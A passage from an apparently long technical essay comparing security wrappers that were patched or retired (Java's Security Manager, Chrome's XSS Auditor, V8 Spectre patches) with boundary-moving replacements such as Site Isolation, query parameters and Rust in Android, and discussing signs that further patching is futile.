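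Java 1.2 replaced this division with least privilege inside a single program. The Security Manager now treated all code as untrusted until someone granted it specific permissions, usually in a policy file. For example, a payroll program could give its own code access to the salary files and deny it to another company's chart library.

The library might still get the salaries indirectly by calling a part of the payroll program that is allowed to read them. To prevent this confused deputy problem, the Security Manager examined the *call stack*, the chain of functions waiting for one another to finish. Every piece of code in the chain needed permission, so a request that began in the chart library failed even if trusted code carried it out.

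But the same rule also blocks harmless requests. In *JEP 486*, Mullan and Buckley give the example of a program that asks for the current date and time. Java has to read its time-zone file to answer, and the program may not have permission to read files. So Java's time code must tell the Security Manager to rely on the time code's own permission instead of the program's. More than 1,200 methods (Java's term for functions) had to raise their privileges this way, and more than 1,000 had to check permissions.

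These methods were spread through Java's code for networking, databases, graphics and much else. The maintainers had to review each change to them, and design every new feature, with the Security Manager in mind. The Security Manager was meant to be a reference monitor, but it was far too large for the complete analysis that Anderson required. Permissions could also combine so that a series of individually safe operations had an unsafe result.

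### Why the maintainers gave up on it

Application developers had an even harder time. A developer who wanted to limit only which files a program could read had to list every other permission the program needed, because the policy had no way to allow everything except reading files. If a library did not raise its own privileges, the application also needed the permissions the library used. Many developers granted all permissions to all code, so the checks still ran but protected nothing. The checks also slowed programs down, and Java left the Security Manager off by default.

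The threats had also changed. Browsers no longer ran applets, and Java mostly ran on servers, where the code was trusted but the data often came from strangers, so an attacker could send data crafted to make trusted code misbehave. On a 2020 industry list of the 25 most dangerous types of software weakness, Mullan counted 19 that the Security Manager could not address. The other six might have justified keeping the Security Manager if it had taken little work to maintain, but it took a lot.

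Java 17, released in 2021, warned anyone who turned the Security Manager on. Mullan and Buckley report hardly any discussion of these warnings and take this as a sign that the Security Manager had become almost irrelevant. This is weak evidence, since a company that depended on the Security Manager could have stayed on an older version. Tomcat, a widely used web server and one of the few projects to ship with policy files, dropped its support, which is stronger evidence. Java 24 disabled the Security Manager permanently, and the maintainers planned to delete more than 50,000 lines of code, including tests.

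Firmstone objected to the plan early on. *Why JEP 411 Will Have a Negative Impact on Java Security* points out that every library would then run with the full permissions of the program that uses it. The chart library could read the salary files, and so could an attacker who took over the library. Firmstone also offered tools to fix the worst practical problems, including one that recorded the permissions a program needed as it ran and another that made the checks faster. But Firmstone agreed that most developers gave up on policy files, and some of the tools' output still needed careful human review.

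Ron Pressler of Oracle's Java team gave the maintainers' side in Inside Java's *Security and Sandboxing Post SecurityManager* (2021), as a personal view. Pressler doubted that an application with millions of lines of its own code was any safer than its libraries, and argued that restricting the whole program from outside, with a container or virtual machine, would be simpler and also cover native code. Pressler thought a protection that people use incorrectly is worse than one they don't use, because it gives a false sense of security.

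This reply doesn't restore what Firmstone wanted to keep. A container can stop the payroll program from contacting unknown servers, but it can't let the program read the salaries while denying them to a library inside it. Mullan and Buckley say they did not aim to provide a replacement for sandboxing within Java. The maintainers gave up finer protection that few people managed to use and relied on coarser protection that many already had, which was a loss for the few applications with a working policy.

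### The XSS Auditor's guess

Chrome's XSS Auditor, introduced in 2010, was designed to block a form of *cross-site scripting* (XSS), an attack that exploits a mistake in a website. Suppose a shop's search page repeats the visitor's search term without checking it. An attacker can send someone a link to that page with a script in place of the search term. When the person opens the link, the shop's page includes the script, and the browser runs it with the same access as the shop's own scripts.

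Chrome's filter, the XSS Auditor, compared the browser's request with the page that came back. If a script in the page also appeared in the request, the Auditor treated it as injected by the request. The Chromium Projects' *XSS Auditor* explains that this could be wrong, because the page might always have contained that script and the filter could not tell the difference. The Auditor is the closest precedent for the classifier guardrails that now scan text before a language model reads it, although it used fixed rules and had the original request for comparison.

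Chrome's script filter, the XSS Auditor, was easy to bypass. *A tale of the weaknesses of current client-side XSS filtering* describes 17 flaws in the filter and a test on several thousand vulnerabilities in popular websites. Automatically generated attacks got through on the first try in over 80% of the vulnerable applications. The test used flaws in which a page's own script mishandles the address. Chromium's documentation lists these as outside the filter's scope, so the figure doesn't measure how often the Auditor failed against the attacks it was meant to stop. Chrome's developers had also stopped treating bypasses as security bugs.

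An attacker could cause false alarms on purpose, which made them a more serious problem. The Auditor originally removed only the suspicious script and showed the rest of the page. An attacker could copy one of the site's own security scripts into a link, and Chrome would treat the genuine script as an attack and remove it. Braun and Mario Heiderich had described the problem in a 2013 paper, according to Braun's *Chrome switching the XSSAuditor to filter mode re-enables old attack*.

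Chrome then changed the default to blocking the whole page. This let a malicious site load another site's page and test guesses about its contents, since Chrome would block the page if a guess was right. A filter meant to keep sites from interfering with each other now let one site read private information from another. Chrome 74 went back to removing scripts. The Daily Swig's *Researcher demonstrates how filter-by-default can introduce further problems for user security* reported that this brought back the old attacks without closing every leak.

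On 15 July 2019, Chrome's developers announced that they intended to remove the Auditor. In *Intent to Deprecate and Remove*, Sepez (2019) gave five reasons: bypasses were plentiful, some legitimate sites didn't work, the filter leaked information between sites, fixing all the leaks had proved difficult, and once the Auditor detected something, "there's nothing good to do". Better detection would have reduced accidental false alarms, but Chrome would still have had no safe response to those an attacker triggered on purpose.

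Mike West, who approved the removal, wrote, "I wish we could have made this work". Chrome disabled the Auditor on 5 August and removed its code for version 78.

It is less clear whether Chrome's filter had protected anyone. Packt Hub quotes Eduardo Vela Nava, a Google security engineer, as saying that Google had found no evidence that the filter stopped any XSS. Vela Nava added that it made developers harder to persuade to fix a flaw, since they saw no need when the browser reported that it had stopped the attack. The researcher terjanq, who had demonstrated one of the attacks on the filter, told The Daily Swig that its blocking mode had been a great protector of vulnerable websites. Neither gave a count of attacks stopped.

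According to Braun, Google's security team had proposed retiring the Auditor earlier, but Chrome's security team rejected the idea. Apple's WebKit, the engine behind Safari, kept its version for two more years. Fulgham (2021) then judged in *Intent to Remove* that the work of maintaining it far outweighed its "small (perhaps nonexistent) benefit". Fulgham also noted that other browsers had moved to newer defences such as Content Security Policy, which lets a website specify in advance which scripts the browser may run, so the browser no longer has to infer which ones are safe.

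## Which replacements worked, and what did they cost?

Chrome's developers kept the XSS Auditor for nine years, but they gave up on their first defences against Spectre within months of its disclosure in January 2018 because colleagues had already spent years building a replacement. Design changes also worked against SQL injection, in which an attacker's text alters a database query, and against memory errors in Android. Each change left some attacks possible, and the burden fell on different people in each case.

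### How a script could read its neighbours' data

Processors calculate much faster than they can fetch data from memory. When a program has to check a value before choosing its next step, the processor predicts the outcome and works ahead while it waits for the value. Engineers call this *speculative execution*. If the prediction is wrong, the processor throws away the results and takes the other path.

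But data that the processor fetched while working ahead stays in the *cache*, a small, fast store for recently used memory. A program can time its own later reads to tell which data came from the cache, and so infer what the processor had fetched.

The rules that keep web scripts apart depend on such checks. If a script requests the thousandth item in a list of ten, the browser compares the number with the list's length and blocks the request. But the processor may already have fetched whatever is stored at that location in memory, which could be part of a password for another site.

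*Spectre is here to stay* (Mcilroy, Sevcik and colleagues, 2019) describes how engineers on V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, built such attacks to test their defences. They concluded that on most processors of the time, a script with any kind of clock could read all the memory of its own process, though the attack did not let it change any. That memory could include another site's data, because Chrome often put an advertisement in the same process as the page around it, even when the two came from different sites. Unlike the vm2 escapes, which followed links between objects, a Spectre attack needs no such link.

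Intel, AMD, ARM and other processor makers had affected products. Mcilroy and colleagues call the weaknesses design flaws rather than bugs, because the processors worked as specified.

### The patches inside V8

An attack needs both a speculative read and a way to measure time, and browser makers tried to remove each. They made clocks less precise, and Chrome disabled SharedArrayBuffer, which lets scripts share memory and can also serve as a clock. Mcilroy and colleagues showed that a script can amplify a tiny time difference until a coarse clock can detect it. Chromium's *Post-Spectre Threat Model Re-Think* adds that even listing all the clocks in a browser is difficult, and that many legitimate applications need precise ones.

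The V8 engineers also changed the machine code that V8 generates from scripts. They measured the cost on Octane, a demanding JavaScript benchmark:

| Change | Slowdown | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| Stop working ahead at every branch in the program | 2.8 times, and up to 5 times on some tests | Attacks that don't depend on a branch |
| Replace certain jumps with a sequence that avoids one kind of prediction | 1.52 times | Other kinds of prediction, and some processors |
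| Force list positions into the valid range, even after a wrong prediction | 10% | Other checks, such as those on an object's type |
| Make reads harmless after any wrongly predicted branch | 19% | Attacks that don't depend on a branch |

Chrome shipped some of these changes in versions 64 to 67. According to Chromium's V8 documentation, they had a negligible effect on Speedometer, a benchmark of ordinary web applications, but slowed heavy computation by up to 15%. Many users would probably have accepted that slowdown for a complete defence.

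The engineers did not think they could make V8's defenses against Spectre complete. In one variant of Spectre, the processor reads an old value from memory before it has finished writing the new one. Mcilroy and colleagues wrote that this variant "defeats everything we could think of". Protecting just one of the places where V8 stores temporary values would have meant redesigning much of its compiler, which might have taken years, with no guarantee of success. Chrome's millions of lines of C++ would have needed protection too.

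The patches were also hard to maintain. One V8 engineer accidentally removed some of the protections by adding an optimisation. The protective instructions never change the result of a correctly running program, so a test that checks only results would still pass without them.

V8's *A year with Spectre* (2019) gives two further reasons for stopping. The added complexity might create new weaknesses, and the work took engineers away from ordinary V8 bugs, which can leak data faster or let an attacker take over the process. The second reason would have been an argument against a full software defence even if the engineers had known how to build one.

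### One site per process

Chrome's replacement was Site Isolation, which puts pages from different websites in different processes. *Mitigating Spectre with Site Isolation in Chrome* (Reis, 2018) explained the change when Google announced it that July. Chrome had always used several processes, but a page usually shared one with the frames embedded in it and the pop-ups it opened. With Site Isolation, a shop's page and an advertisement embedded from another website run in separate processes. A script in the advertisement can still read everything in its own process, but that process no longer contains the shop's data.

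Chrome's engineers also had to keep other sites' private documents out of a malicious page's process. Web pages may load images from any site, so a malicious page could request a private document from someone's bank as if it were an image. The image would fail to appear, but the document's contents would already be in the attacker's process. Chrome therefore began to withhold several types of document when another site requested them this way. The first version of this protection did not cover images, video or PDF files.

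By July 2018, Google had turned on Site Isolation for 99% of desktop Chrome users and kept it off for the other 1% to compare performance. Total memory use rose by about 10% to 13% in real workloads because Chrome ran more processes.

Google could move this fast because it had started years earlier. *Site Isolation* (Oskov, 2019) reports that the desktop launch took five years of development, about 450,000 lines of code and 4,000 changes. The original aim was to limit the damage when an attacker took over one of Chrome's page processes through an ordinary bug. If Chrome's engineers had started only when Spectre appeared, and the work had taken as long, users would have depended on the V8 patches until about 2023.

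The replacement also let Chrome relax some of the earlier defences. Google planned to bring back precise clocks and SharedArrayBuffer on desktop computers, but later decided to offer SharedArrayBuffer only to sites that accept extra restrictions on loading other sites' data. V8's patches remained useful where Site Isolation was off. Site Isolation used too much memory for many Android phones, so from September 2019 Chrome on Android isolated only sites where people enter passwords.

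Chrome's definition of a site also leaves a gap, because two addresses under the same registered domain, such as a company's main page and its maps page, can still share a process. In *Spook.js*, Agarwal, O'Connell and colleagues later demonstrated a speculative-execution attack on Chrome with strict Site Isolation turned on. Other attacks read data from one process to another, and Chrome needs help from the operating system and the processor to stop them.

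Site Isolation has helped against more than Spectre. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a review of security research, cites 94 Chrome bugs from 2014 to 2018, all covered by Site Isolation, that let one site get around its separation from another. Reports of such bugs fell from nine to two in six months. These numbers are small, but they concern the kind of attack that Chrome's engineers originally had in mind.

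### Cloudflare's shared process

Cloudflare Workers, a service that runs customers' JavaScript on servers around the world, faced the same threat but kept running customers' code in a shared process. Each customer's code runs in its own V8 isolate, the same kind of separation that isolated-vm offers former vm2 users. Tens of thousands of customers can share one process, so a new script starts quickly and uses little memory. Giving each customer a separate process would have removed much of the service's advantage.

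Cloudflare's servers instead freeze the clock while a script is calculating, forbid shared memory between scripts, and move data around in memory from time to time. In 2021, the company also introduced a detector, itself a wrapper, that monitors processor activity and moves a script into its own process only if the script looks like a Spectre attack.

*A revisit of remote Spectre attacks on Cloudflare Workers*, by Schwarzl and Pedersen, describes how the company retested this arrangement in 2024 and early 2025. The company's researchers attacked their own script on the live service and read up to 12 bits per second with 99% accuracy, compared with 120 bits per hour in an earlier attack. Once an attacker has found a 256-bit key in memory, reading it takes about 21 seconds at the new speed, down from more than two hours.

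The detector missed the attack for two reasons. It moved a script only after the script had finished its current task, which could take hours. The attack's constant network traffic also distorted the detector's measurement, so the attack looked like an ordinary script that communicates a lot. Neither problem was a flaw in V8's isolates, and a better detector might have caught this particular attack.

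Cloudflare improved the detector, but it also strengthened the boundary. Since September 2025, it has used a processor feature called memory protection keys, which lets the hardware block access to parts of memory within a single process. This closes the direct route the researchers had used to read another customer's data. The feature gives Cloudflare some of the benefit of process isolation without a separate process for every customer. But the processor has only a limited number of keys, and Schwarzl and Pedersen do not consider the feature a complete answer to Spectre.

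Schwarzl and Pedersen found no sign that anyone had carried out such an attack in the previous three years, so Cloudflare's choice may have been reasonable for its business. But the company has to keep searching for new attacks, because it has not moved customers' data out of the attacker's process.

### Keeping a name out of the query

SQL injection is easier to understand than Spectre, and its replacement is far cheaper. Suppose a shop's staff look up customers by name. Their program contains most of a query in SQL, the language that most databases use, and pastes in whatever the employee types. For a customer called O'Brien, the result is:

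```sql
SELECT email FROM customers WHERE name = 'O'Brien'
```

The quotation marks are supposed to show where the name begins and ends. The database takes the apostrophe in O'Brien as the closing mark, tries to read the rest of the name as SQL instructions and reports an error. This error is accidental, but an attacker could choose text that makes the database run a different query.

With a *parameter*, the program leaves a gap in the query and sends the name separately:

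```sql
SELECT email FROM customers WHERE name = ?
```

The database interprets the query before it reads the name, then compares the whole name, including the apostrophe, with the names in the table. The query doesn't use a quotation mark to end the name, so an apostrophe can't end it early, and the program doesn't need to recognise an attack.

Programmers had earlier tried *escaping*, which marks special characters so that the database reads them as ordinary text. Doubling the apostrophe in O'Brien would repair the first query. But the programmer has to do it every time and follow the database's exact rules. Escaping apostrophes doesn't help if the query expects a customer number, because the value has no quotation marks around it. Some attacks also got past escaping because the program and the database used different character encodings.

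Filters can reject legitimate input. One that blocks apostrophes rejects the name O'Brien, and one that blocks SQL keywords may refuse an address containing the word "union". If the shop loosens the filter to accept these customers, it also makes attacks easier.

Parameters also have limits. Most databases accept them only for values, not for the names of tables or columns. If employees can choose which column to sort by, the programmer has to put the column's name into the query's text, and should take it from a fixed list instead of copying what the employee typed. Some database libraries only imitate parameters by escaping the value and joining the strings themselves. Parameters also don't check permissions, so a query will accept a valid customer number even if the employee who entered it has no right to see that customer.

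Most of the remaining SQL injection flaws come from programmers who don't use parameters, or who use them for some values and paste others directly into the query. Java's standard database library has offered parameters since 1997, the year before the hacker magazine *Phrack* published an early description of SQL injection. Yet in 2024, SQL injection still ranked third on the industry list of dangerous weaknesses that Java's maintainers had consulted about the Security Manager.

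Changing one query takes a few minutes and rarely slows the program down. But a large company may have thousands of queries, and it can't fix them all at the database, which receives only the finished text with no record of who wrote which part. Agent developers can't copy the method directly because a language model's prompt has no separate place for values.

### Three defences against memory errors

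Memory errors, the main source of Flash Player's vulnerabilities, are common in C and C++ programs. Over the years, compiler and operating system developers added several layers of protection against them.

Flash had versions of three of them. Adobe's check values for vectors were a kind of *canary*, a secret value that shows when someone has overwritten the memory around it. Flash's less predictable addresses were a form of *address randomisation*, and Control Flow Guard was a form of *control-flow integrity*.

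These layers make attacks harder, but an attacker who can read the program's memory can learn both the canary and the random addresses. According to Chromium's threat model, Spectre makes this possible without any bug that leaks data, and may also help attackers get around some forms of control-flow integrity.

The layers also remain a burden for as long as the program is in use. According to Google (2024), such protections slow products down and often force development teams to choose between security and other goals. Automated testing finds many errors before release, but people have still found vulnerabilities in code that had been heavily tested this way.

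### Android's new code

Around 2019, Android's developers began moving new code to memory-safe languages. They already used Java and Kotlin for much of the system, and they adopted Rust for the parts that need close control of the hardware. Rust's compiler rejects most code that could use memory after releasing it, and a Rust program checks that list positions are in range as it runs. The developers mostly changed their old C and C++ code only to fix bugs.

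In 2019, memory errors made up 76% of Android's vulnerabilities. Google put the share at 24% for 2024, and *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reported that it had fallen below 20% for the first time. The number of memory errors also fell, so the share did not shrink only because other flaws became more common. The Hacker News (2025) gives 223 memory errors for 2019. Google had counted 27 by September 2024 and expected 36 for the full year.

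Vander Stoep also compared how often the errors occur. Android had about five million lines of Rust with one known memory vulnerability, which the developers fixed before release. That is 0.2 per million lines, compared with about 1,000 per million historically in Android's C and C++ code. One case is very little to base a rate on, but even if the Rust code contained five more, the rate would be 1.2 per million lines, more than 800 times lower than for C and C++. A stronger objection is that people have had many more years to search the older code.

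Rust changes spent about 25% less time in review than C++ changes of similar size, and the team had to roll back medium and large Rust changes only about a quarter as often. The developers had expected this safety to slow their work. Many engineers wrote both languages, so a difference in skill probably doesn't explain the gap. Some of it may come from Rust being used in newer parts of Android, where there is less old code to break.

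At the start, however, engineers had to learn Rust, and Google built tools to connect it with existing code and gave the Rust Foundation a million dollars for similar work. Google's own developers didn't add more Rust than C++ to Android until 2025, when they added slightly more.

### Why the old code could wait

It may seem odd that vulnerabilities fell so far while most of Android's code was still in unsafe languages. The explanation is that most vulnerabilities are in new or recently changed code. As code gets older, people find and fix its flaws, and if nobody changes it much, few new ones appear. Google describes this as exponential decay:

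remaining flaws = original flaws × e^(−t/L)

Here t is the age of the code in years and L is the average time a flaw survives. Google used an L of 2.5 years in a simulation based on projects like Android. With that value, if nobody added new flaws, 1,000 existing flaws would fall to about 135 after five years, a factor of 7.4. A study of open-source projects found longer lifetimes, which would give a factor of 3.4.

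In Google's simulation, vulnerabilities fell as developers slowly switched to safer languages, even though the amount of unsafe code kept growing for years, because a growing share of that code was old. Android's actual results were even better than the simulation's. Google thinks its continuing work on the safety of the old code may be one reason, so the improvement can't all be credited to the new languages.

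The formula describes how quickly people have found flaws in the past, but many old flaws may turn up at once if people start searching much harder. Lbath and colleagues report that from July to October 2026, when AI systems had become good at finding bugs, researchers reported severe bugs at least ten years old 6 to 11 times as often as in 2025. Their figures cover all kinds of bugs, and outside the Linux kernel the age is known for only 2% to 3% of records. Android's monthly fixes rose from 25 in October 2026 to 216 in November, according to 窓の杜's *2026年11月のAndroidセキュリティ情報、216件の脆弱性* (2026). We don't know from that total how many were memory errors in old code, but the increase is a reason not to assume the decline will continue at the same pace.

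Rust code can still contain memory errors. Programmers can mark a block of code as *unsafe* to do things that the compiler can't check, such as calling C code. About 4% of Android's Rust code is in such blocks, and the one vulnerability that Vander Stoep counted was in one of them. Scudo, the part of Android that allocates memory, had placed protected areas around the affected data, so the error would have caused a crash instead of giving an attacker control. Bae (2026), in *FORGE Lab uses agentic tools to identify memory safety issues in Rust*, later reported memory errors in Rust's own standard libraries. Some of these errors could affect programs with no unsafe code of their own.

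Replacing old code is becoming easier, at least for small components. Google's *Scaling Memory Safety* describes how the company used AI to rewrite giflib, a C library for GIF images, in Rust. *谷歌Gemini AI助C程式碼移植Rust 意外揪出零日漏洞* (何, 2026) reports that Google compared the two versions on more than 30 million real images. In testing, Google also found a memory error that an earlier patch had introduced into the C version. By the time outside researchers reported that error, Google's servers were already running the Rust version.

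Google then removed the operating-system sandbox around its image decoding, which eliminated the sandbox's overhead and shortened the longest delays. But there is now one fewer barrier to contain an error in the Rust code or the libraries beneath it. The library had only about 3,000 lines, and engineers still had to correct the AI's work where Rust and C code met. This test is too small to show that Google could rewrite the rest of Android's old code the same way.

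### What moved and who paid

| Replacement | What now enforces the boundary | Who did the work | Continuing cost | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Site Isolation | The operating system | Chrome's engineers | About 10% to 13% more memory on desktop computers | Five years to the desktop launch |
| Query parameters | The database | Every team that writes queries | Almost none | Minutes per query, but still incomplete after more than 25 years |
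| Memory-safe languages in Android | The compiler and checks in the running program | Android's developers | Upkeep of the old code and its links to the new | Six years for the share to fall from 76% to below 20% |

Parameters require by far the least work of these changes, yet they have taken the longest to spread. Each team has to adopt them separately, and a team that doesn't may not notice a problem until someone attacks. Site Isolation took hundreds of thousands of lines of code, but one company could build it and turn it on for almost every desktop user at once, and few website owners had to change anything.

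Android's developers were in an intermediate position, since they couldn't convert the whole system at once but controlled what new code went into it. Rust also made their own work easier because its code needed less review and fewer corrections. Cloudflare would have incurred the overhead of full process isolation every time it started a script, so it had a much stronger reason to keep improving its wrapper.

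## What signs showed that more patching would not help?

Cloudflare keeps improving a wrapper that its engineers know to be incomplete, and it may be right to. vm2's maintainers did the same for nine years before they gave up. A team in the middle of such an effort needs to know whether the next repair will leave attackers with fewer ways through or just with different ones. The cases so far suggest six signs that patching has stopped making progress:

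| Sign | Evidence from one case | When people could see it |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers get past the repairs | vm2's maintainers repaired the code that cleans error objects three times, and each repair proved incomplete | After several repairs |
| Bypasses keep arriving through unrelated features | Python 2.2 introduced a new kind of class, which opened new ways out of the rexec sandbox | When the feature arrived |
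| The wrapper depends on a false assumption | V8's checks were supposed to stop scripts from reading other sites' data, but Spectre attacks got around them | Sometimes in advance, but hardly with Spectre |
| The protection makes the component unusable | A program in pysandbox could not delete an entry from a dictionary | In advance, or at the first serious use |
| Upkeep costs more while the benefit shrinks | More than 1,000 Java methods still checked permissions long after browsers had stopped running applets | Mostly in hindsight |
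| Maintainers say the design can't be secured | XmiliaH wrote in 2023 that fixing the latest escapes would mean changing vm2's whole strategy | Late, after years of repairs |

### What people could have seen earlier

Other Python developers had warned Victor Stinner about pysandbox, and on the first day he could have counted how much C code its security depended on. A wrapper's design can be checked in a similar way against Anderson's requirements for a reference monitor. If nobody can list the routes that the wrapper has to guard, there is no way to show that it guards them all.

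Spectre was much harder to foresee. V8's engineers assumed that work a processor discarded left no trace a script could read, and nothing in V8's own design would have shown them they were wrong. But within months of its disclosure, they saw that patching would not be enough.

Failed repairs and bypasses through unrelated features show up only in a project's history, and a young project may have little history. vm2 had no security advisories in its early years, but it already used the approach that its maintainers gave up on in 2023, so anyone who judged it by its record then would have been misled.

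The effort and benefits of further patching are the hardest signs to judge at the time. Flash Player seemed more secure in 2016 than in 2015 because Natalie Silvanovich was finding flaws much less often, yet Adobe announced in 2017 that it would retire Flash. Java's maintainers knew how much work the Security Manager took, but they had to infer how few people still used it.

A maintainer's admission that more patching won't help is easy to recognise, but it usually comes after the other signs. The maintainer may also change course, as Patrik Simek did when he revived vm2 two years after discontinuing it.

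### The programs that nobody withdrew

In every case in the table, developers eventually withdrew the wrapper or moved the boundary. This creates a selection problem, because programs still in use may have shown the same signs.

Suppose 100 programs have been in use for many years, and 90 of them have had a long run of security flaws. Their makers retire ten programs, all from those 90. A long run of flaws would be a poor way to predict retirement, because 80 of the 90 programs with that history are still in use. Someone who studies only the retired programs may miss this, because all ten had a long run of flaws.

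Firefox is a real example, since it has had more recorded flaws than Flash Player and is still in use.

Security fixes sometimes fail in ordinary software too. Lbath and colleagues cite a study of 4,080 security fixes, about 7% of which did not fully remove the flaw. At that rate, about one of the thirteen advisories that vm2 3.11.0 closed would have an incomplete repair, and the maintainers reported one in version 3.11.2. The other two escapes they fixed in that version are more worrying, because the earlier repairs had created them.

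The history of vm2's error cleaning is more worrying, because three repairs in a row were incomplete. If each repair had an independent 7% chance of being incomplete, this would happen about once in 2,900 times. That figure is only a rough guide, since researchers search hardest where a repair has already failed, and error cleaning is one of the worst stretches in vm2's history. Still, the run suggests that the failures had a common cause, which here was that the maintainers had no complete list of the ways one error can contain another.

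### Does patching use up the flaws?

Patching works as a long-term plan if a program has a limited stock of flaws and repairs gradually use it up. Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, looked for evidence of this in a public database of vulnerabilities. If the stock is running down, people should find fewer flaws as a program gets older. The simplest model is:

flaws found per month = (N / θ) × e^(−t/θ)

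Here N is the number of flaws at release, t is the program's age in months, and θ is the average time until someone finds a flaw. Google used a curve of the same shape for Android's old code.

Rescorla examined four operating systems, including Windows NT 4.0 with 111 recorded flaws and Solaris 2.5.1 with 106. Neither a straight line nor an exponential curve showed a significant decline in the rate at which flaws were found for any of them, and the Windows data were too irregular to fit the curve. Rescorla then grouped flaws by the year they first appeared in a released program, from 1997 to 2000. Only the 1999 group showed a clear decline.

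Pooling all 1,391 flaws did produce a downward trend. But this comparison is biased towards showing that flaws are running out, because recently released programs can't yet have any old flaws. Even so, Rescorla's strongest estimate was that half the flaws would remain undiscovered after about two and a half years.

The answer matters because publishing a repair also tells attackers about the flaw. In Rescorla's model, publication reduces the total cost of break-ins only if:

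p × (C_private + C_public) > C_public

Here p is the probability that attackers would have found the flaw without publication. C_private is the cost of the attacks they would then carry out in secret, and C_public is the cost of attacks after publication. If the stock of flaws is practically endless, p is close to zero and publication does more harm than good. Rescorla didn't claim to have proved this, and warned that the data were poor. For example, the database did not record when each flaw had entered a program, so Rescorla had to estimate it from the affected versions.

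For *Milk or Wine*, Ozment and Schechter collected 140 flaws reported in the OpenBSD operating system from May 1998 to November 2005 and searched old versions of the code by hand to find when each had appeared. Of these, 87 were already in the code when the study period began. Reports of these original flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second, a larger drop than chance would easily explain.

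The decline was slow, however. Half of the reported original flaws survived at least 2.6 years after the study began. Ozment and Schechter tried seven statistical models. Using the only one that fitted acceptably, they estimated that people had found about two thirds of the original flaws by the end of the study.

OpenBSD was also a favourable case, because its developers were known for putting security first and had audited the code before the study began. Shi, Zou and colleagues later extended the data to 2020 in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?* and found that flaws per line of code kept falling. The rate also fell in Firefox, where they examined 1,630 flaws from 2011 to 2020. In both projects, however, newly written code was not reliably safer than before. The newest versions may also look safer than they are, because people have had less time to find their flaws.

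None of these studies could measure how hard people were searching for flaws. Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, found that at Mozilla and Tomcat the number of security fixes changed in proportion to the number of people making them. A falling count may therefore mean that a program has fewer flaws or that fewer people are fixing them. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* notes that a dip in published counts often just means people were on holiday or ill.

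Depletion also depends on how many new flaws enter the program. Ozment and Schechter's result concerns flaws that were already there, so nothing could add to that stock. Suppose instead that a program gains *a* new flaws each year, and that a flaw lasts *L* years on average before someone fixes it. If both numbers stay the same, the stock settles at:

remaining flaws = a × L

If a program gains 20 new flaws a year and each lasts 2.5 years on average, it will have about 50 flaws at any time, however long its maintainers keep patching. Better searching shortens the time flaws last, but it does not reduce the number of new ones each year. OpenBSD's developers could control what they added to their own code, but vm2's maintainers had much less control because any new version of Node could add a way to escape the sandbox.

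### A sandbox worth repairing

Attackers have repeatedly escaped Chrome's renderer sandbox, but Chrome's developers keep repairing it. The renderer, which runs a page's scripts and draws the page, runs in a separate process that the operating system prevents from opening the user's files. When a user uploads a photo, for example, the renderer has to send a request to Chrome's main process, which opens a window where the user picks the file.

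The sandbox is a wrapper, but it uses process isolation, so it can protect the user's files without recognising an attack. An attacker can still escape through a flaw in the operating system or in the code that handles the renderer's requests. In March 2025, Google fixed such a flaw on Windows after researchers at the security company Kaspersky found attackers using it.

Chrome's sandbox shows some of the signs in the table. New browser features can add new kinds of request, and a mistake in handling one can let an attacker escape the sandbox. Spectre also disproved an assumption behind the sandbox, but Chrome's engineers kept it when they introduced Site Isolation.

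An attacker usually needs one flaw to take over Chrome's renderer and another to escape its sandbox, whereas a single vm2 escape gave a script the host's full powers. Chrome's developers also decide which requests the renderer may send to the main process, so they can list and review those requests. They don't control flaws in the operating system, but they can limit which parts of it the renderer reaches. Most repairs are in code that runs outside the renderer, so they are less likely than vm2's repairs to give the attacker's script new objects to work with.

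The renderer also remains useful under this protection, since ordinary web pages still work. Without the protection, an attacker who took over the renderer could immediately reach the user's files. The benefit of the XSS Auditor was much less clear.

Google still pays for sandbox escapes, and in 2024 it raised its top reward for a full demonstration to $250,000. Ozment and Schechter suggested that the cost of finding a flaw may be a better measure of security than the number of reports. A high reward suggests that escapes are hard to find, although it also reflects how much the buyer wants to know about them.

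### More flaws or better searching?

Raw counts became even harder to interpret in 2026. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 new CVE entries for the year by 13 November. Another service had counted 48,150 in all of 2025. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck said that searching with AI was behind "a majority of what we're seeing".

The exact share of flaws found by AI is unknown because most entries don't name the tool that found the flaw. Lbath and colleagues found that 2.4% to 2.8% of entries in each quarter of 2026 named an AI system as the finder, and these figures are minimums. They also found that the number of people and organisations receiving credit had risen 2.6-fold from a year earlier, and that 70% of the credits went to first-time finders.

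Some of the growth comes from changes in reporting, as APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) notes. In 2024, for example, Linux developers began assigning CVE numbers to thousands of fixes they had carried over to older versions, according to Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities*.

The same surge in vulnerability reports has affected programs that nobody plans to retire. Chrome's count for the year was up 563% by mid-May, according to *Signs That AI-Assisted Vulnerability Discovery Is Reshaping Disclosure Volumes*. A flood of reports therefore doesn't prove that a program's design is hopeless. vm2's 28 advisories came out during this surge, so some of them may also reflect better searching.

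Counting only the flaws that attackers exploit avoids part of the problem, but the results vary by source. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* found that attackers had exploited roughly 200 flaws within 31 days of publication in the first half of the year, about the same as in 2024 and 2025. Google's researchers counted 141 exploited flaws by the end of August, up from 127 in all of 2025 (Greig, 2026). Neither count helps much in judging a little-used sandbox, which may be easy to escape even if few attackers try.

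It is not clear whether the surge will use up the old flaws. Lbath and colleagues saw no sign that they were running out in the code whose age they could determine. In *Significant raise of reports*, a reader comment on the Linux news site LWN, rgmoore (2026) hoped that developers were clearing a long backlog, but added that they would have to check new code just as carefully before accepting it. In the formula above, searching old code reduces L and checking new code reduces a.

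### The signs that still count

Closer scrutiny can reveal many flaws in almost any program, so a long list of flaws is not a reliable sign that more patching would be futile. Closer scrutiny can also reveal more failed repairs, because more people test each one. Failed repairs are still useful evidence if they are much more common than in other software under similar scrutiny, keep occurring in the same place, or create new ways to escape the guardrails.

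A false assumption is equally serious however many people are looking for flaws. So is a wrapper that makes the component unusable, because usability depends on what the wrapper forbids.

Bypasses through unrelated features also remain a useful sign, but a team has to check when each one became possible. Node 26 enabled a feature that made an unchanged copy of vm2 vulnerable. Better searching may have helped someone find that flaw sooner, but the change in Node created it.

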